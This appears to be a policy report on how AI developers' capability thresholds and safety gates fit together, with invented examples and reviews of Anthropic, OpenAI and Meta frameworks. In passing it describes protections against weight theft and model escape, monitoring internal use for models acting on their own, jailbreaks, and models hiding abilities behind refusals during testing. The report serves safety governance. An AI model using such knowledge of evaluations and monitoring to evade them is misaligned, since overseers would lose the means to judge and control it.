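# Consistency between capability thresholds and safety gates in AI model release decisions

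## What are capability thresholds and safety gates?

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which an AI developer has committed to protect a model more strongly. A safety gate is a decision point, such as the start of a public release, that a model may pass only if it meets stated safety criteria. Developers write both into a frontier safety framework, a published policy for the most capable general-purpose models of the day. It states which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when a model has them. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. Most frameworks cover the same few dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or advanced cyberattacks, and models that act on their own in ways people may fail to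 control.

A release decision depends on both the threshold and the gate, and the two have to match. If a threshold requires protection that nobody knows how to build, the developer can't release the model. A dangerous model can be released if the gate checks for something other than the danger the threshold describes.

### The if-then rule

Most frameworks link a threshold to a gate with a rule that if the model can do X, then safeguards Y (the safeguard requirement) must be in place. In a typical example from Bengio and colleagues, if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the developer adds tighter security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring.

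Anthropic (2023) published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first such policy from a major developer, in September 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December. In between, Anthropic's chief executive called the structure "if-then" in *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (Amodei, 2023) and credited the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation, with first suggesting such policies.

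A model fails an if-then rule only when it can do X and Y is missing. If it can't do X, it passes with ordinary protection, and if it can, it passes once Y is ready. A threshold therefore doesn't ban capable models. Anthropic said explicitly in 2023 that it aimed to make powerful models usable with precautions, since the more dangerous models would probably also be the more beneficial ones.

*Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) argues that a developer that decides in advance what will trigger heavy safeguards can avoid paying for them long before any model needs them, and is less likely to start on them too late. The paper comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

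### One model on its way to release

Suppose a developer begins training a large model called Heron. The developer's framework has a biology threshold, based on OpenAI's 2023 wording, which Heron would cross if it gave someone with an introductory university biology course enough help to create a biological threat. Anthropic and OpenAI have since revised their frameworks, but the original documents lay out the order of decisions clearly.

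**Testing during training.** The developer has to decide whether to keep training, but a model can cross a threshold between two tests. Anthropic dealt with this by setting an alert threshold, which triggers at a level of ability somewhat below the one that worried it. It measured the gap between the two levels in "effective compute", roughly the computing power a model would have taken to train if training methods had never improved. It aimed for a sixfold safety buffer and a test at every fourfold increase. Suppose Heron becomes dangerous at 6 units of effective compute and the tests trigger from 1 unit upwards. In the worst case, the developer tests Heron just short of 1 unit, gets no alert, and tests again just short of 4. The second test triggers the alert while Heron is still a factor of 1.5 below the danger point. This depends on the developer having estimated the buffer correctly,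 which is hard to do for an ability that no model has yet shown.

Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, training could continue after an alert if the company already had the stronger protections against theft and escape in place. Otherwise, it would pause training and work out whether the test had been too cautious. If the model had already passed the threshold, the company would lock down access to the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and senior executives would meet to decide whether to delete them. OpenAI planned to test more often than Anthropic, each time effective compute more than doubled.

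Test results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out what a model can do. A model trained to refuse questions about pathogens may score badly on a pathogen test while still having the knowledge, and someone who stole the weights could cheaply train the refusals away. Both companies therefore committed to testing versions close to the worst case, and OpenAI's plan included versions without safeguards that were specially trained for the misuse in question.

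**Internal deployment.** Next the developer decides whether its own staff and systems may use Heron, which can happen well before any customer has access. Anthropic counted this as deployment. For models over its next threshold, it committed to keep logs of internal inputs and outputs for at least 30 days and to monitor them for harmful use or unexpected attempts by the model to act in the outside world. OpenAI, by contrast, defined deployment as release for external impact, so its deployment gate did not cover a model that only employees used, though its rules on security and further development still applied.

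**External testing.** Outside experts now attack Heron with its safeguards switched on, a practice known as red-teaming. Anthropic's standard for models over its threshold was that world-class specialists, working for at least many dozens of hours on each topic, should fail to extract information that would significantly help someone cause a catastrophe. The tests during training measured what Heron can do without safeguards, and red-teaming measures how much of that ability attackers can still reach with them on. Bengio and colleagues point out that finding no problems doesn't mean the risk is low, and that the outcome varies with who is on the team, how many rounds of attack they get and what tools the model has access to.

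**Limited release.** The developer may then open Heron to a small group of vetted users. Anthropic had in mind users such as cancer researchers who need biology skills that would be harmful in other hands. OpenAI listed restricting access to trusted parties among the safeguards that might reduce a risk to an acceptable level. Limited release can therefore be a step towards general release or a model's final stage.

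**General release.** The last decision is whether the residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards, is low enough to let anyone use the model. OpenAI's 2023 rule graded risk as low, medium, high or critical, and allowed deployment only if the risk with safeguards in place was medium or below. Some developers refer instead to a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The decision can also depend on how the model is released. Anthropic wanted red-teamers to attack every form of a model it offered, and warned that publishing the weights might make the test impossible to pass, because users could then remove the safeguards.

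The process can continue after release. If Heron's developer later discovered that its tests had missed an ability, Anthropic's 2023 rule would require the developer to stop taking on new customers for the model and check existing uses for serious risk.

### Useful enough, and too dangerous

Heron must also meet a capability floor, which is the minimum useful performance a developer requires before releasing a model. The floor and the threshold are both capability criteria, so "capable enough" refers to the floor when a product manager is asking whether a model is useful enough to release, and to the threshold when a safety researcher is asking whether it is capable enough to worry about.

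The floor and the threshold often apply to nearly the same skill. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a model that helps scientists develop new medicines and might equally help terrorists develop new toxins. Suppose Heron's developer wants to sell it to pharmaceutical laboratories and sets a floor of 60 on a test of practical biology, while its safety team believes the danger begins around 75. As training raises the score, Heron clears the floor, which removes one obstacle to release, and then crosses the threshold, which adds a heavier safeguard requirement. Unless someone finds a way to separate the useful biology from the harmful biology, the developer can't improve the product past that point without triggering the requirement.

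Safeguards can make a model less useful. A filter that blocks questions about dangerous pathogens will probably also block some questions from vaccine researchers, and Bengio and colleagues list this possible trade-off between stronger safeguards and performance among the challenges for policymakers. Heron could score 80, above the threshold, when the safety team tests a version with its refusals trained away, but only 55, below the floor, for a customer whose questions the filter often blocks.

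Those two scores describe different versions of the model, so they don't contradict each other. The threshold concerns the model's underlying ability, because that is what a thief would get, while the floor concerns the product customers use. A developer can go badly wrong by confusing the two. In 2023, Anthropic warned about the most obvious way to do this: testing the commercial version, seeing it refuse, and concluding that the model lacks the ability.

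### Where the thresholds come from

Someone has to decide to set the threshold at 75 rather than 65 or 90. People ultimately care about harm, and a test score is only a rough guide to it. A risk threshold sets the limit directly in terms of harm, as a likelihood and a severity. Aviation has used such limits for decades. In the United States, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A compute threshold, at the other extreme, counts only the computing power used in training. The EU's AI Act uses one, set at 10^25 operations, to pick out models for closer scrutiny. Compute is easy to measure but is a poor guide to danger, while risk is very hard to measure. Capability is a compromise between the two, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives as the reason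 capability thresholds became the most common kind.

Koessler and colleagues argue that developers should still start with risk and use it to help set capability thresholds. First, a developer, or preferably a regulator, states how much risk is acceptable. Analysts then model how a capability could lead to harm. They use this risk model to identify the capability level at which risk would exceed the limit, and the safeguards that would bring it back under.

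In an example with invented numbers, the limit is that one model may add at most 0.1 percentage points a year to the chance of a mass-casualty biological attack. Analysts estimate that a model able to coach a novice would add 1 point if released with no safeguards. That exceeds the limit, so the ability to coach a novice becomes a capability threshold. Safeguards must then remove at least 90% of the added risk to bring it down to 0.1 points. Because the threshold and the safeguard requirement both come from the same limit, it is much easier to check whether they are consistent.

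Using one unit for every danger also helps a company notice if it has set its cyber threshold at a far riskier level than its biology threshold. Koessler and colleagues add that companies tend to ask whether an ability could lead to disaster but neglect how likely that is, which can make thresholds too strict.

Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can estimate these risks reliably. In the example, a tenfold error in one direction would mean that the model needs no extra safeguards, while a tenfold error in the other would mean that safeguards must stop 99 percent of the added risk. An error that large would not be surprising, because there is so little history to calibrate against. A hard numerical limit also gives a company a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions rather than strictly determine them, and want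 developers to rely mainly on capability thresholds until the estimates improve. That seems right, but developers have not gone even that far in public. Bengio and colleagues found in 2026 that frameworks typically contain no explicit quantitative risk thresholds.

Companies use the word "threshold" for both halves of the if-then rule, which causes some confusion. The Frontier Model Forum separates the two. An "enabling capability" threshold is a capability threshold in the ordinary sense. It marks an ability that could enable extreme harm if the developer released the model without additional safeguards. Meta's example is "PhD level proficiency in biology". An "acceptable deployment" threshold is the criterion at the safety gate. It applies to a model that has already crossed the enabling capability threshold, and it concerns whether the safeguards make release safe enough. The Forum has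 a matching threshold for further training.

Testers can at least try to examine the enabling threshold with tasks and scores. The acceptable-deployment threshold requires a judgment that combines the model's ability, the expected strength of the safeguards and how well society could cope with an attack. OpenAI says safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but a developer can't tell from a biology score how much minimizing is sufficient. A risk model of the kind Koessler and colleagues describe would connect the score to that decision, which otherwise depends on someone's judgment.

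### Who tests, who advises, who decides

OpenAI described the division of labour most fully in 2023. Its Preparedness team ran the tests and kept a scorecard of risk levels. A Safety Advisory Group, drawn from across the company, reviewed the evidence and made recommendations. The chief executive, or a person they named, made the decision and could do so without the group, but the board of directors could reverse it. In the second version of the framework, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group still recommends anything from approval to stronger protections, and leadership still decides. A third version may follow, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework.

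Anthropic's first policy put a Responsible Scaling Officer in charge of ensuring that the company kept its commitments. The officer reported quarterly to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside panel whose members hold no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also provides for external review of the company's risk reports. Across the industry, though, Bengio and colleagues found few outside assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks, and no standardised external audits.

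At an AI company, the people who measure a danger are often not the people who build the protection against it. Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, a "high" score from the Preparedness team required hardened security, which the Security team both implemented and assessed. The advisory group and the chief executive then had to judge whether those safeguards were enough for the danger the Preparedness team had measured.

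## When do a threshold and a gate fit together?

When one team measures a danger and another builds the protection against it, somebody has to check that their criteria match, preferably before a finished model is waiting on the answer. It helps to write the release rule as a formula. Let c be a model's capability and s the safeguards around it. R(c) is the requirement, meaning the least protection that a model of capability c needs. A developer may release the model only if

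s ≥ R(c)

where "≥" means "meets or exceeds".

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, describe nearly the same rule but add a third term, the tolerated level of risk. For any tolerance and capability threshold, some minimum level of safeguards keeps risk within the tolerance, so fixing any two of the three determines the third. In their invented example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, needs level 3 security against theft to keep the yearly risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1%.

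A simple risk model shows where R(c) can come from. Take the limit from the earlier biology example, 0.1 percentage points of added risk a year, and call it T. Let H(c) be the risk that a model of capability c would add with no safeguards. If the safeguards remove a share s of that risk, then (1 − s) × H(c) remains, and this must be no more than T. So

R(c) = 1 − T / H(c)

whenever H(c) is above T, and zero otherwise. A model that would add 1 point needs safeguards that remove 90% of the risk, as before. At 2 points it needs 95%, and at 10 points 99%. The formula also works backwards. If the best available safeguards remove 95%, the developer can't release any model that would add more than 2 points without them. Campos and colleagues think developers will often be in this position, because so few safeguards exist against the worst dangers that capability is the main thing left to adjust.

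In practice, s is more than one number. Campos and colleagues separate protection against theft or escape, protection against misuse, and positive evidence that a model capable of harm won't cause it. A model must meet each requirement that applies, so an excellent misuse filter doesn't make up for weights that are easy to steal.

Nobody can yet calculate R(c) from a real framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) reviewed 12 companies' policies and found that none set a measurable level for misuse safeguards, such as a limit on how often attackers can get around them. No company had shown that its pairs of thresholds and safeguards keep risk below a stated limit, either. The formula is therefore an idealisation, but it makes mismatches easier to spot.

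### Seven tests

The seven tests below are this report's own framing of the problem, not an industry standard. The examples are invented, and some involve Heron, the imaginary model from the previous section.

1. Coverage: every capability level has a requirement. A framework fails if it lists safeguards for a "high" model and leaves the "critical" row blank.
2. Satisfiability: some achievable safeguard meets each requirement. No filter could meet a rule that it must never let a single harmful request through.
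3. Agreement: no two rules give opposite verdicts on the same model. If one policy clears every model that scores below 70 in biology and another holds back every model above 65, Heron gets both verdicts at 68.
4. Monotonicity: more capability never requires less protection. A developer would fail by requiring a filter that blocks 95% of harmful requests at 60 points and only 90% at 80 points.
5. Common threat model: the threshold and the safeguard address the same harm. If the threshold concerns amateurs who ask a public chatbot for help with a pathogen, better encryption of the weights does nothing about them.
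6. Timing: the evidence exists when the gate needs it. A gate for internal use can't depend on a red-team report if red-teaming starts a month after employees get the model.
7. Next step after failure: the rules provide for a model that doesn't pass. Heron fails red-teaming, and nobody at the company knows whether to retrain it, restrict it or shelve it.

A developer can fail the satisfiability test on purpose. A requirement that no safeguard can meet is in effect a ban on models at that level, and the developer may want one. Campos and colleagues recommend that the developer pause development until good enough controls exist. The ban becomes a problem when nobody knows about it, because the people who wrote the requirement assumed someone else could meet it.

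Monotonicity needs testing because clauses about marginal risk (the risk a model adds to what other available models already pose) can break it. In 2025, Stelling and colleagues found such clauses in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks. Anthropic reserved the option to lower its safeguard requirement if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection, since its own model would then add little risk. In the formula, H(c) shrinks when a competitor releases a similar model, and R(c) shrinks with it. A developer could therefore release a stronger model next year with weaker safeguards than today's model needs.

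The reasoning is sound for one company considering one release. But if every company uses it, each can cite the others as justification, and Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could weaken collectively. A developer that keeps such a clause can at least compare models under the same outside conditions. If it could release either of two models on the same day, the more capable one should never need less protection.

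Checking for a common threat model takes more work, because thresholds and safeguards often use different units. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) propose expected harm as the shared unit for misuse. For each route to harm, they multiply the number of attempted attacks per year by the chance that an attack succeeds and by the damage a successful attack does. Suppose criminals attempt 200 attacks a year, 2% succeed, and each success does $50 million in damage. The expected harm is $200 million a year. A model that raises the success rate to 3% adds $100 million. A safeguard protects against this threat only if it lowers the number of attacks these criminals attempt, their success rate, or the damage they do when they succeed.

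A threshold and a gate can assume the same attacker but use different units, such as when the threshold is about attackers and the gate counts requests. A filter that blocks 95% of harmful requests can remove less than 95% of the risk, because an attacker can ask more than once. If each request has an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. To connect the threshold to the gate, the developer needs to know how quickly it notices and bans people who keep trying.

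### A filter that cannot pass

Suppose Heron's developer builds a filter with three settings. The safety gate requires the filter to block at least 95% of harmful requests. The capability floor here requires at least 95% of legitimate tasks to succeed with the filter on.

| Setting | Harmful requests blocked | Legitimate tasks that succeed | Meets the gate? | Meets the floor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
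| Loose | 85% | 97% | No | Yes |
| Medium | 95% | 92% | Yes | No |
| Strict | 99% | 80% | Yes | No |

The filter can meet either criterion alone, but no setting meets both. The safety team and the product team could therefore each read their own document and see nothing wrong.

The developer could relax the floor to 92%, which lets the medium setting pass. Customers would then see 80 failures in every 1,000 legitimate tasks, instead of the 50 the original floor allowed. Or it could relax the gate to 85% and use the loose setting, which would let through 150 of every 1,000 harmful requests instead of the 50 the original gate allowed. If the 95% came from a risk limit like the one above, this amounts to tripling the limit. Smaller concessions, such as a gate at 90% or a floor at 93%, still leave no setting that passes.

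For this kind of conflict, Amazon Web Services' customer guidance, *RAIRC04-BP02 Consider trade-offs between release criteria*, recommends mapping which criteria compete, reconsidering the thresholds in light of the product's priorities, and recording the reasons for the choice. Under this approach, the developer can adjust both numbers. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act on their own, instead proposes that the developer first set hard caps on catastrophic events and rule violations, along with minimum standards for audit evidence, and then make the system as useful, fast and cheap as possible within those limits.

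Under that template, Heron's developer would drop the 95% floor, discard the loose setting, and choose the medium one as the more useful of the remaining two. Managers might still decide that a product with a 92% success rate isn't worth selling, but the written criteria would no longer rule out every setting. For a danger on the scale of a biological attack, this seems the better order of priorities.

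The developer might instead change who gets access to the model. Anterola and colleagues represent access as a multiplier on expected harm. They set it at 1 for public access through an API, an interface that lets customers use a model while the developer keeps the weights. The multiplier is below 1 for vetted access and can be above 1 for published weights.

Suppose vetting cuts harmful requests to a quarter of the public level. On the loose setting, 15% of that quarter gets through, which is 3.75% of what an unfiltered public release would allow. The gate was meant to hold that share to 5%, so Heron meets the gate's purpose, and 97% of legitimate tasks succeed. Heron would still fail the gate as written, because the filter blocks only 85% of harmful requests. To benefit from limited access, the developer would have to restate the gate in terms of the total harm that gets through.

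The developer could also run two settings at once. Suppose vetted customers account for 90% of legitimate tasks and 20% of harmful requests. If they get the loose setting and everyone else gets the strict one, the developer blocks 96.2% of harmful requests overall, and 95.3% of legitimate tasks succeed. Both averages pass even though no single setting does. But unvetted users get a product that fails at one in five legitimate tasks.

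This depends on how well the vetting works, and a real danger may require cutting exposure to far below a quarter of the public level. Anterola and colleagues calculate from their own rough estimates for cyberattacks that access controls would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of the public level to keep a model's added harm below $1 billion a year. They offer this as an illustrative target for auditors, who would need to know how often vetting admits the wrong people and how often attackers take over approved accounts.

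### A review that starts too late

The two criteria can also leave a gap between them. Suppose a developer sets its cyber threshold at 60 points on a 100-point test, but its review procedure, which another team wrote a year earlier, starts at 65. A model that scores from 60 to 64 has crossed the threshold and needs stronger safeguards, but nobody reviews whether it has them. Someone will notice the filter problem because it stops a launch, but this gap doesn't, so the developer may learn of it only after something has gone wrong.

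Moving the review down to 60 closes the gap in the written policy, but the developer still needs a buffer like Anthropic's for growth between tests. Suppose capability grows 5 points a month and the developer tests every six months. A model can gain 30 points between tests, so the alert threshold has to be at 30, which is 30 points below the capability threshold. A model that scores 29 triggers no alert, but it reaches 59 by the next test and triggers the alert then, before it crosses 60. If the alert were at 45, a model that scored 44 would cross 60 a little over three months later and reach 74 by the next test.

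The gap between alert and threshold must be at least the growth per month multiplied by the months between tests. This only guarantees that someone notices before the model reaches the threshold. If safeguards take another three months to build, the developer needs 15 more points of warning, and the alert falls to 15. Nearly every model might trigger an alert that low, which would make it useless. Testing every month works better because one month between tests plus three months of preparation requires a gap of 20 points, so the alert can be set at 40.

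Campos and colleagues recommend that developers do most of their risk management before the final training run, using scaling laws (observed relationships between training effort and performance) to predict which thresholds the model will cross. Strong protection against theft takes a long time to build, and a safety team that works well ahead of launch faces less commercial pressure to cut corners to meet a release date.

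Developers already receive such warnings. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers announced that their new models had triggered early alerts, or that they couldn't rule out that the models had crossed a threshold. But the arithmetic above assumes steady growth and accurate measurement, and neither is a safe assumption.

How sudden a jump looks also depends on what the developer measures. Anterola and colleagues collected results from a simulated attack on a corporate network that takes 32 steps. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 never completed the attack in 10 attempts. In April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. An alert based on completed attacks would have given no warning before the April models. The average number of steps completed rose more gradually, from 11 for Claude Opus 4.5 in November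 2025 to 16 for Opus 4.6 and 22 for both April models. A developer could have set an alert based on average steps months ahead.

### Where the ideas come from

The tests for coverage and agreement follow Heimdahl and Leveson's *Completeness and Consistency in Hierarchical State-Based Requirements* (1996), which dealt with similar problems in software engineering. A set of requirements is complete if it specifies a behaviour for every possible input, and consistent if it never specifies conflicting behaviours for the same input. Heimdahl and Leveson checked these properties in the requirements for TCAS II, the system that warns airline pilots of a possible collision.

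Applying the idea to release rules starts with writing down the condition that triggers each rule. Together, the conditions should cover every case, and no two that lead to different verdicts should be true at once. If one rule covers scores below 60 and the next covers scores of 65 and above, the list leaves out 60 to 64. Heron's double verdict at 68 arises because 68 is both below 70 and above 65. A computer can run this check if the rules are precise enough, though some of the conflicts it finds may never matter, such as one that occurs only for a model that is expert at designing viruses but fails basic biology.

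A framework can pass both checks and still be impossible to satisfy. For example, it might set exactly one requirement for every score, but the requirement for a score of 80 might call for something the developer cannot build.

The idea of deadlock comes from operating systems, where several programs share one machine. Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani (1971), in *System Deadlocks*, gave four conditions that must all hold:

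- Each task claims exclusive control of the resources it needs.
- Tasks hold on to what they have while they wait for more.
- Nothing can take a resource away from a task before the task has finished with it.
- The tasks wait in a circle, each holding something that the next one has requested.

Their everyday example is traffic around a square with a car stuck at each corner. Each car needs the space in front of it, which another car occupies, and can't leave its own space until that one is free.

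Something similar can happen to Heron. The safety team won't approve the model until red-teamers have attacked the final version. The red-teamers won't start until the product team freezes that version, and the product team won't freeze it until the safety team approves. Everyone is following the rules, but none of them can proceed. An approval is more like an event than a resource such as a disk drive, so the definition in *Deadlock*, a set of university lecture slides by Back, fits this case more easily. It includes waiting for an event that only another member of the blocked group can produce.

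One remedy Coffman and colleagues describe is to put the resources in a fixed order and let each task request only resources later in the order than those it already holds. The equivalent for Heron is to freeze the model, then attack it, then decide whether to approve it, so that no step depends on a later one.

However, the filter example is a deadlock only in a broader sense than Coffman's, in that the criteria leave no permitted next step. Computer tasks can deadlock even when the machine has enough resources for each of them, and running them one at a time would avoid the problem. Reordering steps wouldn't give Heron's developer a filter setting that passes, so the developer has to change the numbers, the filter or the access.

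Coffman's other conditions for deadlock also apply only partly to release decisions. Several teams can read the same test report at once, so evidence doesn't require exclusive control, although a red team's time does. Some computers can't take a resource back from the process holding it, but a chief executive can often waive an approval that is holding everyone up. Deadlock stops a computer from doing useful work, but blocking a release may be the gate's purpose. If no safeguard can bring Heron's risk under the limit, the developer shouldn't release it and needs a rule for what to do with the model in the meantime.

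## How do current frameworks tie safeguards to capability levels?

The largest AI developers each publish something like R(c), the minimum protection a model with capability c needs, though mostly in prose. As of December 2026, the latest versions appear to be Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4 (July 2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* 2 (2025), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* 3.1 (2026), and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* 2 (April 2026).

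OpenAI's framework is the oldest. The rewrite it announced in August 2026 doesn't seem to have appeared, but the company's practice has changed since then. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes a safety review that a model must pass to move from research to use by staff, and another before release.

### Hacking: OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical level. A model reaches the High level in cyber if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It could do so by automating either whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations.

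A model reaches Critical if, with tools but no human help, it can find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws the defenders don't know about) of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. It also reaches Critical if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

When a model reaches High cyber ability, OpenAI must have strong security around the weights, safeguards against misuse before external release, and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. Misalignment here means the model itself causes harm, without a malicious user. The third requirement closes part of a gap in OpenAI's 2023 deployment gate, which didn't cover models that only employees used, but it applies only to cyber. High biological ability triggers the first two requirements, and High self-improvement ability triggers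 only the first.

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development for models at the Critical level, whether or not OpenAI plans to release them. A model this capable could be used against military systems, industrial systems or OpenAI's own infrastructure even if it stayed in-house. OpenAI hasn't published a standard for sufficient safeguards at this level, and the framework requires it to halt further development until it has specified one. When OpenAI wrote this in 2025, it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. In August 2026, it said it couldn't rule out that a model called Astra had reached that level, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

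The process starts with automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can find that the model has crossed the threshold or hasn't, or ask for deeper research such as expert red-teaming. If the model has crossed it, staff write a second report listing each way the severe harm could happen, the safeguards against it, how well they work and the residual risk. As in 2023, the group only makes a recommendation to the chief executive or a delegate, who also appoints its members.

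OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is more precise than anything from the other three companies. But OpenAI doesn't state how likely such harm may be once safeguards are in place. The company promises to set a pass mark for each safeguard and suggests evidence such as how quickly it fixes a known jailbreak (a trick that gets round a model's safeguards), but it has not published any pass marks. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman credited the 2025 version with clearer thinking about how tests and safeguards fit together, but complained that it didn't specify the level of assurance, which he thought made it not much of a commitment.

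The Critical threshold also has a timing problem. OpenAI requires safeguards for Critical models during development, but it requires the full set of automated tests only before deployment. It will test a checkpoint during development if its forecasts and threat models suggest a severe risk. If those forecasts miss the risk, OpenAI may not discover that a model is Critical until it prepares to deploy it, when the safeguards should already have been in place.

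### Hacking: Meta's test scores

Meta first lists catastrophic outcomes, then works out scenarios that could lead to each and assesses how much a model would contribute. One outcome is a cyberattack, made much cheaper or easier by AI, that causes mass casualties or "significant financial loss". In the matching scenario, attackers break into an organisation whose defences are typical of its kind. Meta rates a model High if deploying it "could substantially contribute" to a scenario, meaning it would be a material factor in the outcome.

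Meta publishes an actual score for the first step. Suppose Heron takes Meta's simple hacking puzzles and gets ten attempts at each. If it scores below 75% in every category, Meta rates it "moderate or lower" and requires no special safeguards against these attacks. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta rates it provisionally High, blocks the planned deployment and moves on to realistic attacks. (Meta garbles this rule when it restates it, and seems to send models that score *below* the mark to the harder tests, but the rest of the passage makes the intention clear.)

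The mark is easier to reach than it sounds. If Heron solves a puzzle on only 13% of its attempts, it has a 75% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. The score is therefore a sensitive warning sign, which is what a developer wants from an inexpensive first test.

Meta's example of a confirmed High rating is a model that completes an attack on a corporate network of several machines, at least once in ten attempts, without setting off the standard defences. Taken alone, this example would exclude a model that completes the attack every time but always triggers an alert. In April 2026, two models completed the realistic attack that Anterola and colleagues tracked, but showing that either model met Meta's example would also require a record of the alerts.

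The rating also depends on how Meta plans to release the model. For an app, Meta tests the model with added tools. For published weights, it also trains the model further on the dangerous skill, because users could do the same. Heron might be rated High if Meta publishes its weights and Moderate if Meta releases it as an app. This is a sensible way to handle access, and it avoids the problem in the filter example, where the gate could not account for vetting.

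Once a model is High, Meta will deploy it only if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower. In cyber, the model must "consistently" refuse high-risk requests, but Meta gives no figure for this. In biology, Meta gives figures it calls illustrative for a refusal test named BioTIER. At least 80% of responses must be refusals or otherwise safe, and at least 40% when the tester uses a typical set of adversarial attacks. Meta gives a capability score only for cyber and a safeguard score only for biology, so a reader can't check both halves of the if-then rule in either domain.

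The BioTIER figures are still progress, since in 2025 Stelling and colleagues had found no company with a measurable level for misuse safeguards. But a 40% refusal rate is low. If a model only just meets it, and attempts are independent, someone who tries twice has an 84% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer. One unsafe answer is far from enough to build a weapon, and Meta says it may raise the figure for more capable models. But Meta also promises "consistent refusal" against the best attacks discovered so far, which seems hard to reconcile with a model that fails 60% of the time.

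Meta's definition of its Critical level conflicts with its rules for rating and deploying models. Meta says it rates models before applying safeguards, but a model can be Critical if it enables a scenario that couldn't happen without it and whose risk "cannot be mitigated in the proposed deployment context". Meta then allows deployment if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate. A model that is Critical because its risk can't be mitigated can't meet that condition unless Meta changes the deployment plan, and then it might no longer be Critical. Meta may intend this, but the framework should make that clear.

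The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign the rating. Meta says in one place that either can approve deployment, and in another that the Chief AI Officer must approve it. This difference would matter mainly if the two disagreed about a launch.

### Biological weapons: Anthropic's plans and recommendations

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a weapon that could do catastrophic damage and then use it.

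The upper threshold concerns novel weapons whose consequences would be at least comparable to those of COVID-19. A model crosses it by being able to replace the rare experts whose scarcity is now the main barrier to such weapons. Anthropic's example is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes that could use the model to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

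Anthropic's framework lists two columns of safeguards for each threshold. The first covers what Anthropic plans to do itself, and the second covers what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the second column on its own, because the overall risk depends on what other developers do.

At the lower threshold, Anthropic's own plans nearly match what it recommends for developers in general. It plans to keep or improve its existing "ASL-3" protections, which include classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, exemptions for trusted users, continual red-teaming and security controls. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the product or stealing the weights. Anthropic expects to keep meeting this standard, though it makes no guarantee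 against attackers who adapt.

The columns differ at the upper threshold. Here Anthropic plans to apply protections "at least as strong" as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and to share what it learns about the worst threats with policymakers. But it recommends that even well-resourced attackers be unlikely to bypass the safeguards reliably or to cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. It thinks this would probably require security around level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, where higher levels protect against more capable attackers. Anthropic says it expects to meet its recommendation for the lower threshold, but doesn't say so for the upper one. In the formula's terms, it has published two values of R(c) for the same model and applies the lower one to its own releases.

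A change to ASL-3 makes this gap more worrying. In May 2025, Anthropic stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders. It argued that the weapons danger at that level came from many people using an unguarded model, which a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to cause than theft. That argument was reasonable for amateurs but is much weaker for the upper threshold, where one well-funded team with stolen weights could be enough to create the danger. Anthropic is free to go beyond ASL-3, but its written plan doesn't commit it to doing so.

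In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, his review of the first version of the policy to have two columns, Zvi Mowshowitz objected more generally that if the recommendations describe what it takes to keep the world safe, then anything less from Anthropic is insufficient by its own account. I think he is right about what the columns imply, although they at least let outsiders see the gap between them. Anthropic must also discuss in its regular Risk Reports whether it has crossed the thresholds and, where relevant, whether it meets the matching recommendations.

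Internal experts draft those reports, and colleagues look for weaknesses in them. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about deployment or development. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust learn of the decision afterwards, but must approve the report if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are already dangerous.

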